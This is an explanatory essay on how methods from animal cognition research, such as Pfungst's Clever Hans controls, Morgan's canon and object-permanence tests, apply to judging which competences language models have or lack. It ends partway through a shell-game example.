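# What animal cognition research suggests about missing competences in language models

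## How animal minds are tested and what a language model is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes comparative cognition as "the study of cognition across the tree of life". The field's usual subjects are animals such as apes, crows, dogs, bees and octopuses. Many of its experiments test abilities that need no language, such as keeping track of a hidden object, navigating, learning what causes what, and preparing for a later need. Researchers have recently begun to apply the same methods to artificial intelligence (AI), including language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model can write fluently about balls and cups, but that does not show whether it has the ability a dog uses to keep track of a ball it has seen disappear under a cup.

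Animals cannot report what they think, so researchers have to infer it from what they do. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, a founding text of the field from the 1890s, Morgan illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary chronometer that tries to explain other timepieces from the movement of their hands. It knows only its own mechanism, so it would probably assume every clock has a mainspring, including the kitchen clock that runs on falling weights. Morgan thought people are in the same position with animals, because each person knows only their own mind at first hand.

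Stories about clever animals are therefore weak evidence of how animals think. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, George Romanes concluded from anecdotes in 1882 that almost every species shows intelligent thought, but in 1898 Edward Thorndike rejected the anecdotes, ran systematic experiments and held that animals learn by trial and error. Experimenters since then have tried to build situations in which rival explanations predict different behaviour. Crows, for example, drop nuts onto roads and collect the cracked pieces. They may have learned that cars crack nuts, or they may have a habit, older than cars, of dropping nuts from a height. Only the first explanation predicts that an approaching car will affect how often they drop nuts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a first step, which is to compare how often crows drop nuts with and without an approaching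 car, while allowing for the season, the time of day and the distance to the nearest nut tree.

### Clever Hans

The best-known warning in the field is the case of Hans, a horse in Berlin. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching him with a counting frame and chalk, much as a school teaches children. By 1904 Hans was tapping out answers with his right forefoot. He appeared to add fractions, spell words using a numbered table of letters, give the date of any weekday and name musical notes. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made an ordinary circus trick unlikely. On 12 September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, declared that they had found no trick and that the case deserved serious investigation.

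Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst conducted the experiments that followed. The decisive one tested whether Hans could think for himself or depended on something in the questioner, by asking him questions when nobody present knew the answer. Pfungst (1911) reports the results in *Clever Hans*. In one series, the experimenters showed Hans number cards. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When nobody knew it, he was right in 8% of 49. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the result. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so fatigue or stubbornness could not explain the difference.

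Even when the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans could pick up cues from someone else. When the questioner named dates without knowing their weekdays, Hans got 4 of 14 right, well above his usual rate for such questions. His keeper was standing nearby and turned out to know the weekdays for those four dates.

Pfungst next looked for the sense through which Hans was getting help, starting with sight. When large blinders hid the questioner, Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly (6%). When he could see the questioner, he answered 89% of 56 questions correctly. In an earlier test with smaller blinders, Hans strained to see around them, and in more than a third of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether he could see the questioner. Hans got 72% of those doubtful trials right. Anyone who had counted them as trials without sight would have concluded that he needed no visual cue.

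Hans was responding to head movements that his questioners made without knowing it. They bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and he began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up, often too slightly for an onlooker to notice, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this explanation by making the movements on purpose. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. Hans even started tapping without being asked a question, whenever Pfungst stooped to write a note.

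Stumpf's report of 9 December 1904 explained how this had come about. Von Osten rewarded correct answers with bread and carrots, and over the years Hans had learned to stop tapping at the small movement that accompanied them. Hans was remarkably good at perceiving tiny changes in posture, but nobody had set out to teach or test that skill.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (2025), see the same pattern in AI. Neural networks that recognise objects in photographs can match or beat people in accuracy, yet their accuracy can collapse after changes to the image that no person would notice. The networks had relied mostly on superficial features such as texture, so it was a mistake to infer that they recognised objects as people do, despite their accuracy.

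### Three terms

Hans's tapping is a case of associative learning, which means learning from repeated pairings of stimuli, actions and rewards. In Ivan Pavlov's simpler example, a dog that has often heard a bell just before food arrives learns to salivate at the bell alone. Associative learning is the rival explanation animal researchers most often have to address, because it can produce behaviour that looks like reasoning.

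A control condition is a version of a test in which rival explanations predict different results. In Pfungst's trials with a questioner who didn't know the answer, for example, the horse should succeed if it was doing arithmetic and fail if it was reading the questioner's cues.

A transfer test is a new task that shares the principle of a learned task but not its surface features. *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues, 2020) describes one that Amanda Seed and colleagues gave to rooks in 2006. Food lay in a transparent tube containing a trap. Moving a stick one way brought the food out, and moving it the other way dropped the food into the trap for good. A bird could master this by associating some visible feature of the tube with reward. Seed and colleagues therefore gave the trained birds other tubes with the same working parts in different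 arrangements. Some rooks succeeded within a few trials, which the experimenters took as evidence that those birds understood something about the causes involved.

### Morgan's canon

In 1894, ten years before the Hans affair, Morgan proposed a rule against over-attribution, which means crediting a subject with a capacity it lacks. His canon forbids explaining an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if one "which stands lower in the psychological scale" is enough to explain it. One of his examples was his own dog, which learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan thought that the dog had lifted the latch by accident, got out, and over time learned to repeat the movement. This explanation doesn't require the dog to understand latches.

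Morgan warned against reading his canon as a preference for the simplest explanation, as most people now do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes his remark that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". The New World Encyclopedia's *C. Lloyd Morgan* reproduces a qualification he added in 1903, that the canon does not exclude explaining behavior by a higher process when there is independent evidence that the animal has that process.

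The philosopher Fitzpatrick takes the objection further in *Against Morgan's Canon*. When the evidence fits two explanations equally well, Fitzpatrick points out, a researcher can stay neutral instead of choosing the lower one. A standing preference for the lower explanation also risks under-attribution, which means denying a subject a capacity it has. And "simpler" has several meanings, which can favor different explanations. If humans and chimpanzees behave alike, one sophisticated mechanism inherited from a common ancestor may be a simpler history than two different mechanisms that evolved separately. An associative explanation can also require many assumptions about the animal's past experience.

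The usual defence of preferring associative explanations is that associative learning is very widespread, and so more probable to begin with. This has some force, since nearly all vertebrates and several invertebrates, including honeybees and cuttlefish, learn by association. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worry that the defence is circular. If researchers choose association whenever two explanations fit the evidence equally well, it will look more widespread than it is. The criticism leaves room for a narrower rule that before crediting a subject with a sophisticated capacity, researchers should test that explanation against the specific simpler process they have reason to think the subject has.

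Only this narrower rule is of much use for language models. Arguments from common descent, or from how many species share a process, do not apply to a system that did not evolve. The relevant rival explanations are also different, and Voudouris and colleagues warn that they can be counterintuitive because they would not normally arise for a human subject. A tester needs to know roughly how the systems work to find them.

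### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine how it turns an input into an output. The network receives text as tokens, which are chunks of characters that often occur together. Voudouris and colleagues note that a common number such as 100 can be a single token rather than three digits. This matters for any test that depends on individual digits or letters.

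In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually follows. The error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. An automatic procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the process repeats with more text, over trillions of tokens. To produce text, the finished model selects a likely next token, adds it to the input and repeats.

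Predicting text well takes more than grammar. Someone guessing the next word after "the rock fell on the bottle and the bottle" will do better if they know something about rocks and bottles. One view is that training gives the network a world model, an internal representation of how an environment is arranged and changes, which it can use for prediction. Another is that the network mainly learns how people write about the world. Both can be partly true, perhaps to different degrees for different subjects.

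The second stage turns a predictor of text into something people can use. Developers train the model on examples of instructions followed by good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain as much reward as it can. The model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Reinforcement learning was originally inspired by research on animal learning, and it has the same problem von Osten had, which is that reward strengthens whatever led to the correct answer, whether or not the trainer intended it.

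Several additions to this basic design change what a test can measure. A multimodal model also takes in images or video. Typically, the software cuts a picture into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers that the network processes alongside the text, so the model can receive the layout of a scene without a description in words. Written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, is text that a model produces before it answers. Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can store intermediate results in writing. A direct answer is one given without written reasoning, so it depends only on the computation inside the network. A tool is a separate program, such as a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter. The model outputs a request in a set format, other software carries it out, and the result comes back as new input.

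An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions and the results are added to its input. An agent repairing a faulty program might run the program, receive an error message, change a line and run it again, continuing for minutes or many hours. Its weights normally stay fixed throughout. It carries information from one step to the next mostly in the record of the work so far, along with any notes it has saved.

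The same model can therefore be several different test subjects. Suppose the task is to say which of three cups hides a ball after a series of swaps. A model that answers directly has to track the ball internally. With written reasoning, it can note the ball's position after each swap, and with a tool, it can write a short program to do the tracking. The model might answer correctly in all three cases, which is one reason to distinguish performance (what a subject does on a task) from competence (the capacity behind it). The model's own explanation of how it did the task can't be relied on, because it is also text produced by the same training and may not describe what the network did.

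### The common-sense proposal of 2020

Much of the present comparison between animals and AI goes back to a 2020 article by Shanahan, Crosby, Beyret and Cheke, three AI researchers and a psychologist. Common sense was an old problem in AI, and the usual tests for it were verbal. In one kind, the reader has to decide what "it" refers to in a sentence about a falling rock that smashed a bottle because "it" was heavy. If the last word changes to "fragile", "it" refers to the bottle instead of the rock.

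Shanahan and colleagues thought this was the wrong place to start. To understand the sentence, a reader must know what a rock is, which requires knowing what an object is. Falling involves motion and space, and smashing involves causes. They argued that these concepts come before language and that human language depends on them. Many animals have them to varying degrees, but the AI systems of 2020 did not. Agents trained by reinforcement learning could do well in simulated worlds by exploiting regularities among pixels, then fail to use an unfamiliar object. GPT-3, OpenAI's text-only language model of that year, struggled with inferences that people find easy. Shanahan and colleagues even suggested that training on text alone was arguably "an insuperable barrier" to ever fully matching humans in this respect.

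As a remedy, they proposed training agents in rich three-dimensional simulations and then giving them transfer tests from animal research, as the Animal-AI environment was built to do. An agent would pass only if it succeeded on the first trial or within a few, without further training on the new task.

The weak point in the argument is its inference from the order of evolution. Animals understood objects, space and causes long before humans had language, but it does not follow that a system which starts from language can never acquire that understanding. Since 2020, leading models have also begun to take in images as well as text and to act through tools.

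Language models have become very good at work that few people can do. Epoch AI, a research group, runs a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. The best scores are now many times higher.

That progress is hard to reconcile with any general claim that language models cannot reason. It is weaker evidence about the foundation that the 2020 article described. Mathematics problems are well suited to training by reward because their answers consist of symbols that other software can often check. Solving them does not require a model to track a particular object behind a particular screen. The models may have acquired an understanding of objects, space and causes from text and images, although Shanahan and colleagues doubted that this route would work, or they may have only part of that understanding and do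 advanced mathematics without the rest. These two possibilities predict different results on the kinds of tests that researchers designed for animals.

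## When a failed test shows that a competence is missing

A language model that fails a test designed for animals may lack the capacity being tested, or it may have the capacity and fail for another reason. The terms for this distinction come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker who never ran out of memory, got distracted or made a slip. Real speech contains many false starts and changes of plan, so linguists have to infer the underlying rules from imperfect evidence.

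The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, using infants as a model. In experiments, babies look longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, yet they drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Firestone suggests that babies expect objects to fall but have poor control of their hands.

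Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim, who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, although Nim was only one chimpanzee.

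Chomsky's definition of competence mentions knowledge, and people disagree about whether a machine can know anything. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid the word "knowledge". They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A defender of a model could use this definition to excuse any failure by saying that conditions weren't ideal. That excuse is credible only if a tester can name the obstacle, remove it without giving away the answer, and see the failure disappear, as happened in the experiments on infants and gravity.

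### Chimpanzees that memorised a matching test

In a matching task, an animal sees a sample picture and has to choose the same picture from a set. Success seems to show that the animal can recognise two things as the same. In 1967 Farrer trained three chimpanzees on 24 four-choice matching problems. Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos (1975), in *Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey*, explain that their success was misleading because each problem always had the same pictures in the same places, with the same one correct. The chimpanzees had separately learned which picture to press in each of the 24 displays. They chose correctly even when Farrer left out the sample. Changing the order of the problems made no difference, but their scores fell when he faded out part of a display or reversed the symbols.

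Bruner and colleagues ran into the same problem while training rhesus monkeys for radiation research. They trained 21 monkeys on a fixed set of 40 two-choice problems, then tested them without the sample. Eleven had memorised the answers, and the other ten were matching the sample. The two groups had taken about the same number of trials to become accurate, so ordinary scores could not have distinguished them. After months of practice, another monkey got 98% right on a set of 200 four-choice problems with no sample in view.

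The experimenters then changed the training so that each picture was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and appeared on either side. The monkeys that had been memorising switched to matching and became as accurate as the others. Thirteen more monkeys trained only on balanced problems in random order, and none of them memorised. So the monkeys that memorised were capable of matching, but their first set of problems hadn't required it.

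The same is probably true of chimpanzees. Oden, Thompson and Premack (1988), in *Spontaneous Transfer of Matching by Infant Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, trained four infants with only two items. All four then matched new items, including solid objects and pieces of fabric, without feedback on which choices were correct. It would have been over-attribution to credit Farrer's chimpanzees with matching because of their scores, and under-attribution to conclude from the trials without a sample that chimpanzees can't match.

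### Arithmetic errors that came from splitting numbers

Voudouris and colleagues use arithmetic as their example of under-attribution in language models. The main evidence comes from *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), which tested the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models received long numbers in chunks of three digits, counted from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0. Adding 3529456 gives 11831536, which the models had to produce as 118, 315 and 36. The chunks of the answer therefore covered different decimal places from those of the numbers being added.

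Singh and Strouse put commas in the numbers, which forced the split to start from the right, so that 8302080 became 8, 302 and 080. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%. Dollar signs and hash marks in the same places worked about as well, so the gain probably wasn't due to commas being common in written numbers. Adding tokens while keeping the split from the left didn't help, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain either.

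GPT-3.5's errors also followed a pattern. When the answer had more digits than either of the numbers being added, the model was right only 8.25% of the time. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries, which makes addition harder for people, had no clear effect. The model seems to have been following a systematic procedure that the misaligned chunks disrupted. When Singh and Strouse had it rewrite each problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when they supplied the commas. GPT-3.5 could add these numbers, and the ordinary test understated its ability.

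But the way numbers are split can also affect what a model learns. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small networks from scratch to add three-digit numbers. They separately varied whether a network received the numbers whole or digit by digit, and whether it had to produce the answer whole or digit by digit. Networks that produced one digit at a time learned faster and more reliably, however they received the numbers. Just before the answer began, the experimenters could detect all three of its digits inside the networks that produced whole numbers, but only the digit due next inside the others.

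Two models that split numbers differently may therefore have learned to do addition in different ways, and a fairer format at test time won't change that. This affects comparisons between models because developers still split numbers differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have tokens for numbers of up to three digits. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about 10% reported how the models split numbers.

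Leading models now rarely make these addition errors. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight of them on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and found that they added almost perfectly.

### Hidden obstacles and unfamiliar mechanisms

Millière and Rathkopf think that language model researchers doubt a model's successes more readily than its failures. They call one resulting error auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure always shows a missing competence. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a model fail even when it has the competence.

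One reason a model can fail a test despite having the competence is that the task makes an extra demand. For example, a tester might check whether a model is sensitive to grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". To answer correctly, the model has to make an explicit judgment about language as well as being sensitive to the grammar. Hu and Frank compared this method with checking which sentence the model assigned the higher probability, and found that models often did better on the probability check.

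A model can also fail a test because it does too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step before it answers. In one test, it had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then had to get larger jars. It favoured "jars" with few repetitions and "glow sticks" with more.

The third is interference between two mechanisms in one network. Researchers have observed this in small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A network can develop a general method and still do badly on new sums because answers it memorised earlier interfere with that method. Its results improve once further training removes the memorised answers.

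A comparison can also be unfair because one side faces an obstacle that the other doesn't. Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen added a few examples to the input, the models did as well as people or better.

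It isn't always clear what counts as an obstacle. Webb and colleagues found that language models could solve letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then gave models similar puzzles with the alphabet in a scrambled order, and the scores dropped. They concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting positions in a list, which the models did badly without tools. Millière and Rathkopf would settle such cases by asking whether the failure arises in the parts of the system that produce its successes. Answering that usually requires examining the model's internal workings, which outsiders often can't do with commercial models. An easier check would be to supply the letter positions and see whether the model then solves the puzzle.

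The other error Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a capacity because it works differently from the human one. They would call a model competent at addition if it had learned a general method, even one that no person uses. A model that had only stored a huge table of sums and answers would not be competent, because it could not handle a sum missing from the table.

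Real models may fall between these two cases. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), reports Nikankin and colleagues' finding that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small mechanisms that each respond to a narrow numerical pattern. If these together gave the right answer to every sum within some range, it would be odd to deny that the model could add within that range. Whether it could add in general would depend on how it handled sums outside the range. A reasonable rule is that a different mechanism counts as the same competence if it meets the same standard over the same range of cases, including unfamiliar ones. Farrer's chimpanzees would fail by this rule, because what they had learned no longer worked after a change as small as mirror-reversing the symbols.

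### Five findings that people call "lacking" a capacity

When someone reports that language models lack a capacity, the evidence may be any of five quite different results.

The most serious result is no sign of the capacity, even in tests that remove the likely obstacles. Firestone's example is a 2018 study in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. All nine scored at or near chance. The best network failed one problem after a million examples, although people learn it from six. Firestone could find nothing unfair about the test and concluded that the difference from people was real. Even this kind of result applies only to the systems tested. Kim and colleagues had taken their result to show a basic limitation of networks that lack feedback connections. But in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception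 in humans and machines* (2021), Funke, Borowski and colleagues found that visual reasoning tasks might not need feedback mechanisms.

A model may instead show a capacity only when it reasons in writing. Kreitner and colleagues tested models that did badly at multiplication and division when they used little or no written reasoning. None scored above 60% on a measure of how many leading digits were correct. They improved greatly when they could reason at length, but a single calculation then took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens. (The experimenters told the models not to use calculators but couldn't rule out that commercial models secretly did.) Millière and Rathkopf compare this with a student who can't solve a problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. It would be wrong to say that the student can't solve the problem. But if a model has to respond quickly or cheaply, the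 time and money that written reasoning takes may matter as much as the ability.

Other capacities appear only with tools. A model that can't multiply reliably may get every product right with a calculator, provided it uses the calculator whenever multiplication is needed and enters the correct numbers. The competence then belongs to the model and calculator together. Van Duijn and colleagues compare this with a philosophical argument that a notebook someone reliably consults is part of that person's memory. The comparison is useful for judging what an agent can do, but testing the agent with its tools doesn't show what would happen if the tools failed.

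A model may also succeed on ordinary cases and fail on longer or unfamiliar ones. Van Duijn and colleagues describe tests in which McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The decoding procedure is the same either way, so the difference suggests that the model relied partly on guessing probable text. Later models that use written reasoning do much better, but the probability of the answer still affects them.

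Failure on long cases is harder to interpret. If a system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). A low score on the long version therefore doesn't show that the system can't do the individual steps. A tester can compare scores at several lengths to see whether they fall at the rate such small errors would produce or drop suddenly.

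Finally, a model may represent information without using it. Researchers can look for such information with a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact from the activity inside a network. If the probe succeeds, the information is probably there, although a powerful probe may have computed the answer itself. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to alter the relevant activity and see whether the output changes. Van Duijn and colleagues say that such evidence is scarce for language models and mostly absent for agents. A related pattern appears in the output of models that have correctly defined a rhyme scheme such as ABAB and then failed to write lines that follow it. Different instructions or a little more training may be enough to bring out a capacity of this kind, so treating it as absent is risky.

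### The argument from animals

The general case for expecting gaps in language models has four steps:

1. Animals keep track of objects, find their way, learn causes and perhaps prepare for the future, all without language.
2. They get these capacities from evolution or from bodily experience.
3. Language models have had neither.
4. So language models probably lack these capacities.

The evidence on whether animals have these capacities often comes from very few animals. Farrer studied three chimpanzees, Oden and colleagues four, and the sign-language project one. Samples this small can mislead. Three monkeys picked at random from the 21 that divided into memorisers and matchers would have had about a 12% chance of all being memorisers and a 9% chance of all being matchers. About one in five three-monkey studies would therefore have suggested that all the monkeys solved the task the same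 way.

With good controls, testing a few animals is enough to show that some members of a species can do something, and the argument depends only on that, but it can't show how common the ability is or which of two species is better at it. Poor controls are a bigger danger than small samples. Bruner and colleagues calculated that a monkey could score significantly above chance on 40 two-choice problems by memorising only 14 of them and guessing the rest.

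Replication is the usual protection against misleading results, but few laboratories keep apes, and an animal that has learned a task can't be tested on it again as a new subject. In research on matching, Bruner and colleagues tested another species, using shocks instead of food, and found that some animals memorised as Farrer's chimpanzees had, while others didn't. Oden and colleagues then found real matching in chimpanzees. Later experiments have also reversed negative findings. For example, dogs that had failed one test with hidden rewards passed others. It is therefore reasonable to start the argument from findings that have held up across several methods and laboratories, but not from a single striking result.

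**Where do these competences come from?** Everything an animal can do comes from evolution, experience or both, so this step is hard to deny. But like the 2020 argument from the order of evolution, it doesn't show that a system couldn't acquire the competences another way. If bodily experience is essential, a system may need to act and see the results. If the competences come mostly from evolution, they may instead depend on a long process that preserved whatever helped animals to succeed, and other processes might achieve the same result.

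The premise that language models have had neither evolution nor bodily experience is becoming less true. Models have not evolved, but training also preserves whatever leads to success. They have no bodies, but many now receive images, and agents act and get results. For example, an agent that deletes a file can no longer open it. Van Duijn and colleagues note that this feedback reaches the model mostly as text in its input. It changes the weights only if developers later train on records of the agent's actions. An agent's experience with files is also still very different from an animal's experience of moving around and handling things.

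The conclusion doesn't follow, because evolution and bodily experience are not the only sources of the relevant information. The training text is another source, since the people who wrote it had bodies and their writing reflects how the world is arranged. For example, Abdou and colleagues found that language models trained only on text represent colour words in an arrangement that resembles human colour perception.

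The clearest example comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could recover the positions of the discs from the network's internal activity. When the experimenters changed that activity to represent a different board position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. It had learned to keep track of the board and used this record to predict moves.

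What the network learns depends heavily on its training data. Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello network trained on random games passed tests for a consistent picture of the game, while one trained on games from human championships did not. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that random play reaches many more positions than skilled play, which keeps to a small part of the game. Human writing is selective in the same way as the championship games, because people describe what they find worth mentioning.

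Video could fill some of the gaps, since a camera records ordinary falls and collisions that nobody would write down. Researchers have already used video to train systems that generate interactive environments for agents. But pictures don't automatically supply what text leaves out. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models with vision have struggled with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and that a large 2026 study still found many of the known problems.

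The argument from animals therefore gives a reason to look for gaps but can't show that they exist. It is most plausible for facts that people rarely write down. A story may mention that someone put the keys in a drawer and later took them out, but it is unlikely to say that they were still there every time someone walked past.

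## Object permanence and tracking hidden things

An animal has object permanence if it represents a hidden object as still existing and being in a particular place. Researchers usually test for this by hiding something the animal wants and letting the animal search for it.

An animal can succeed in such a search for other reasons. To follow a rolling ball by eye, it only has to keep finding the ball in what it currently sees. To find a ball under a cup, it may only have to remember where it last saw the ball. State tracking means updating a record of a hidden situation as events change it. It need not involve objects, since a program can do it with a bank balance. These abilities produce different results when a hidden object moves. Suppose someone puts a ball under a cup and then slides the cup across the table. A subject that only remembers where it last saw the ball will search the empty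 spot where the ball disappeared. To find the ball, the subject has to represent it as still under the cup and update its position as the cup moves.

### Piaget's stages and the A-not-B error

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget devised the standard tests while watching a few infants, and controlled experiments have since reproduced much of what he saw. He divided the development of object permanence into six stages. In the first three, up to about eight months, infants don't search for an object once it is out of sight. In the fourth they do, but an infant who has repeatedly found a toy at place A reaches for A again even after watching someone hide the toy at place B. Psychologists call this mistake the A-not-B error.

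Infants mostly stop making the error after about 12 months. In the fifth stage they can handle visible displacements, in which the toy moves from one hiding place to another in plain view. They learn to handle invisible displacements last, at about 18 months. In these, an adult closes a hand around the toy, puts the hand under cover A and then cover B, and opens it to show that it is empty. The child never sees the toy leave the hand, so it has to work out that the toy is under A or B, and that if A is empty the toy must be under B.

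Piaget judged object permanence by whether infants searched for a hidden object, which probably made his ages too late. At about two and a half months, infants already react when an object passes behind a screen and fails to appear in a window in the screen. The A-not-B error also looks more like trouble with reaching than a false belief about where the toy is. Infants make it more often after more successful reaches to A, and after a longer wait between seeing the toy hidden at B and being allowed to reach. This is as expected if they know where the toy is but can't hold back a practised movement as the memory fades. Even adults make the error if the task is demanding enough.

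### Apes, dogs and birds

Many mammals and birds search in the right place after watching food disappear. Rhesus macaques get past the A-not-B error at about four months and apes at about eight. Apes can still find the food after a 30-second delay, although they make more mistakes. These animals must keep something in mind while the food is out of sight, but it may be only the place where they last saw it.

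Invisible displacement is harder to explain that way. In 2006 Barth and Call gave 24 great apes and 24 children aged two and a half a series of hiding tasks with three cups. In one task, the experimenter moved the food under the cups in a small container, which came out empty. In another, called transposition, the experimenter moved the cup holding the food to a new position. In a third, the experimenter turned the whole platform holding the cups. The apes did about as well as the children on most tasks and better on transposition. A half turn of the platform was especially hard for both groups.

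Apes could still have succeeded by following a simple rule, such as choosing the last cup the container went to or the cup nearest the container. Collier-Baker and colleagues therefore ran control conditions in which such rules would lead to the wrong cup. The two chimpanzees they tested still found the food, so at least some chimpanzees don't depend on those rules.

Controls twice changed the conclusion about whether dogs understand invisible displacement, in which food is moved while hidden. Several studies from 1981 to 1993 reported that they do. In 2004 Collier-Baker and colleagues found that dogs tended to search wherever the moving container had ended up, so they had apparently not been working out the food's hidden path. Müller and colleagues then used a moving container in a visible displacement, where the dogs could see what happened to the food. The dogs did worse there too, so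 part of their earlier failure came from the equipment. Either the container attracted them more than the food's location did, or they failed to treat the food as separate from it.

This doesn't show that dogs would pass without the container. In tests that don't use one, dogs find the food after a baited cup slides sideways or the platform makes a quarter turn, but not after cups cross paths or the platform makes a half turn. Apes did clearly better than dogs in a direct comparison. Dogs seem able to keep track of a hidden object only when the movements are simple.

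Experimenters have reported success at invisible displacement in five species of the crow family and five of the parrot family. Most used a fixed series of tasks that became harder over many sessions, which gives a bird time to learn a rule. Few controlled for such rules, although Zucca and colleagues did with Eurasian jays. Jays and jackdaws also found food after the cups moved, while carrion crows did not. Goffin's cockatoos succeeded after every rotation of the platform, including a half turn, but the experimenters moved the rewards with magnets, and many birds can sense magnetic fields.

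Jaakkola pressed these objections in a 2014 review, *Do Animals Understand Invisible Displacement?* She treated success within about 20 to 30 trials as a sign that an animal had not simply learned a rule during the test, and few studies met that standard. She found convincing evidence only for great apes, though other reviewers add parrots. The best evidence for parrots came later, from a single grey parrot called Griffin. In 2020 Pailian and colleagues hid two to four coloured pompoms under cups, swapped the cups up to four times and asked for a particular colour. Griffin did better than children aged six to eight, and about as well as university students on most kinds of trial. He had spent decades in a laboratory, so his results are weak evidence about parrots in general.

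Newly hatched chicks are useful because experimenters can control everything they have seen. A chick becomes attached to an object it sees soon after hatching and tries to stay near it. In 1998 Vallortigara and colleagues let chicks that were attached to a red ball watch it go behind one of two screens, then held them in a transparent cage. After about three minutes, the chicks still went to the correct screen. They could have done this by remembering where they last saw the ball. In *Intuitive Physical Reasoning about Occluded Objects by Inexperienced Chicks* (2011), Chiandetti and Vallortigara gave chicks a choice where that memory would not help. After the object had disappeared, each chick faced two screens that differed in height, width or slant, and only one could have hidden something of that size. The chicks preferred that screen, even when they had never been able to touch or peck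 the object.

Chicks, at least, therefore don't need to handle objects to have this expectation. They either hatch with it or acquire it within days by looking. Overall, there is strong evidence that animals can represent a hidden object that stays put, but much weaker evidence that they can track one through movements they can't see. Only the first ability is widespread enough to support a general contrast between animals and language models.

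### Why the order of the swaps matters

The shell game is a transposition task. Someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups and swaps the cups in pairs, and the player has to say where the ball is. Guessing gives 33%. Here is a game with four swaps, in which the ball starts at position 1:

| Swap | Positions exchanged | Ball afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
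| 3 | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 2 |

The ball's final position depends on the order of the swaps, not just on how many there are of each kind. If both swaps of 1 and 2 came first, followed by 2 and 3 and then 1 and 3, the ball would end at position 3. Each swap is a function *s* from old positions to new ones, applied to the result of the previous swap, so the ball's final position is *s*₄(*s*₃(*s*₂(*s*₁(1)))).

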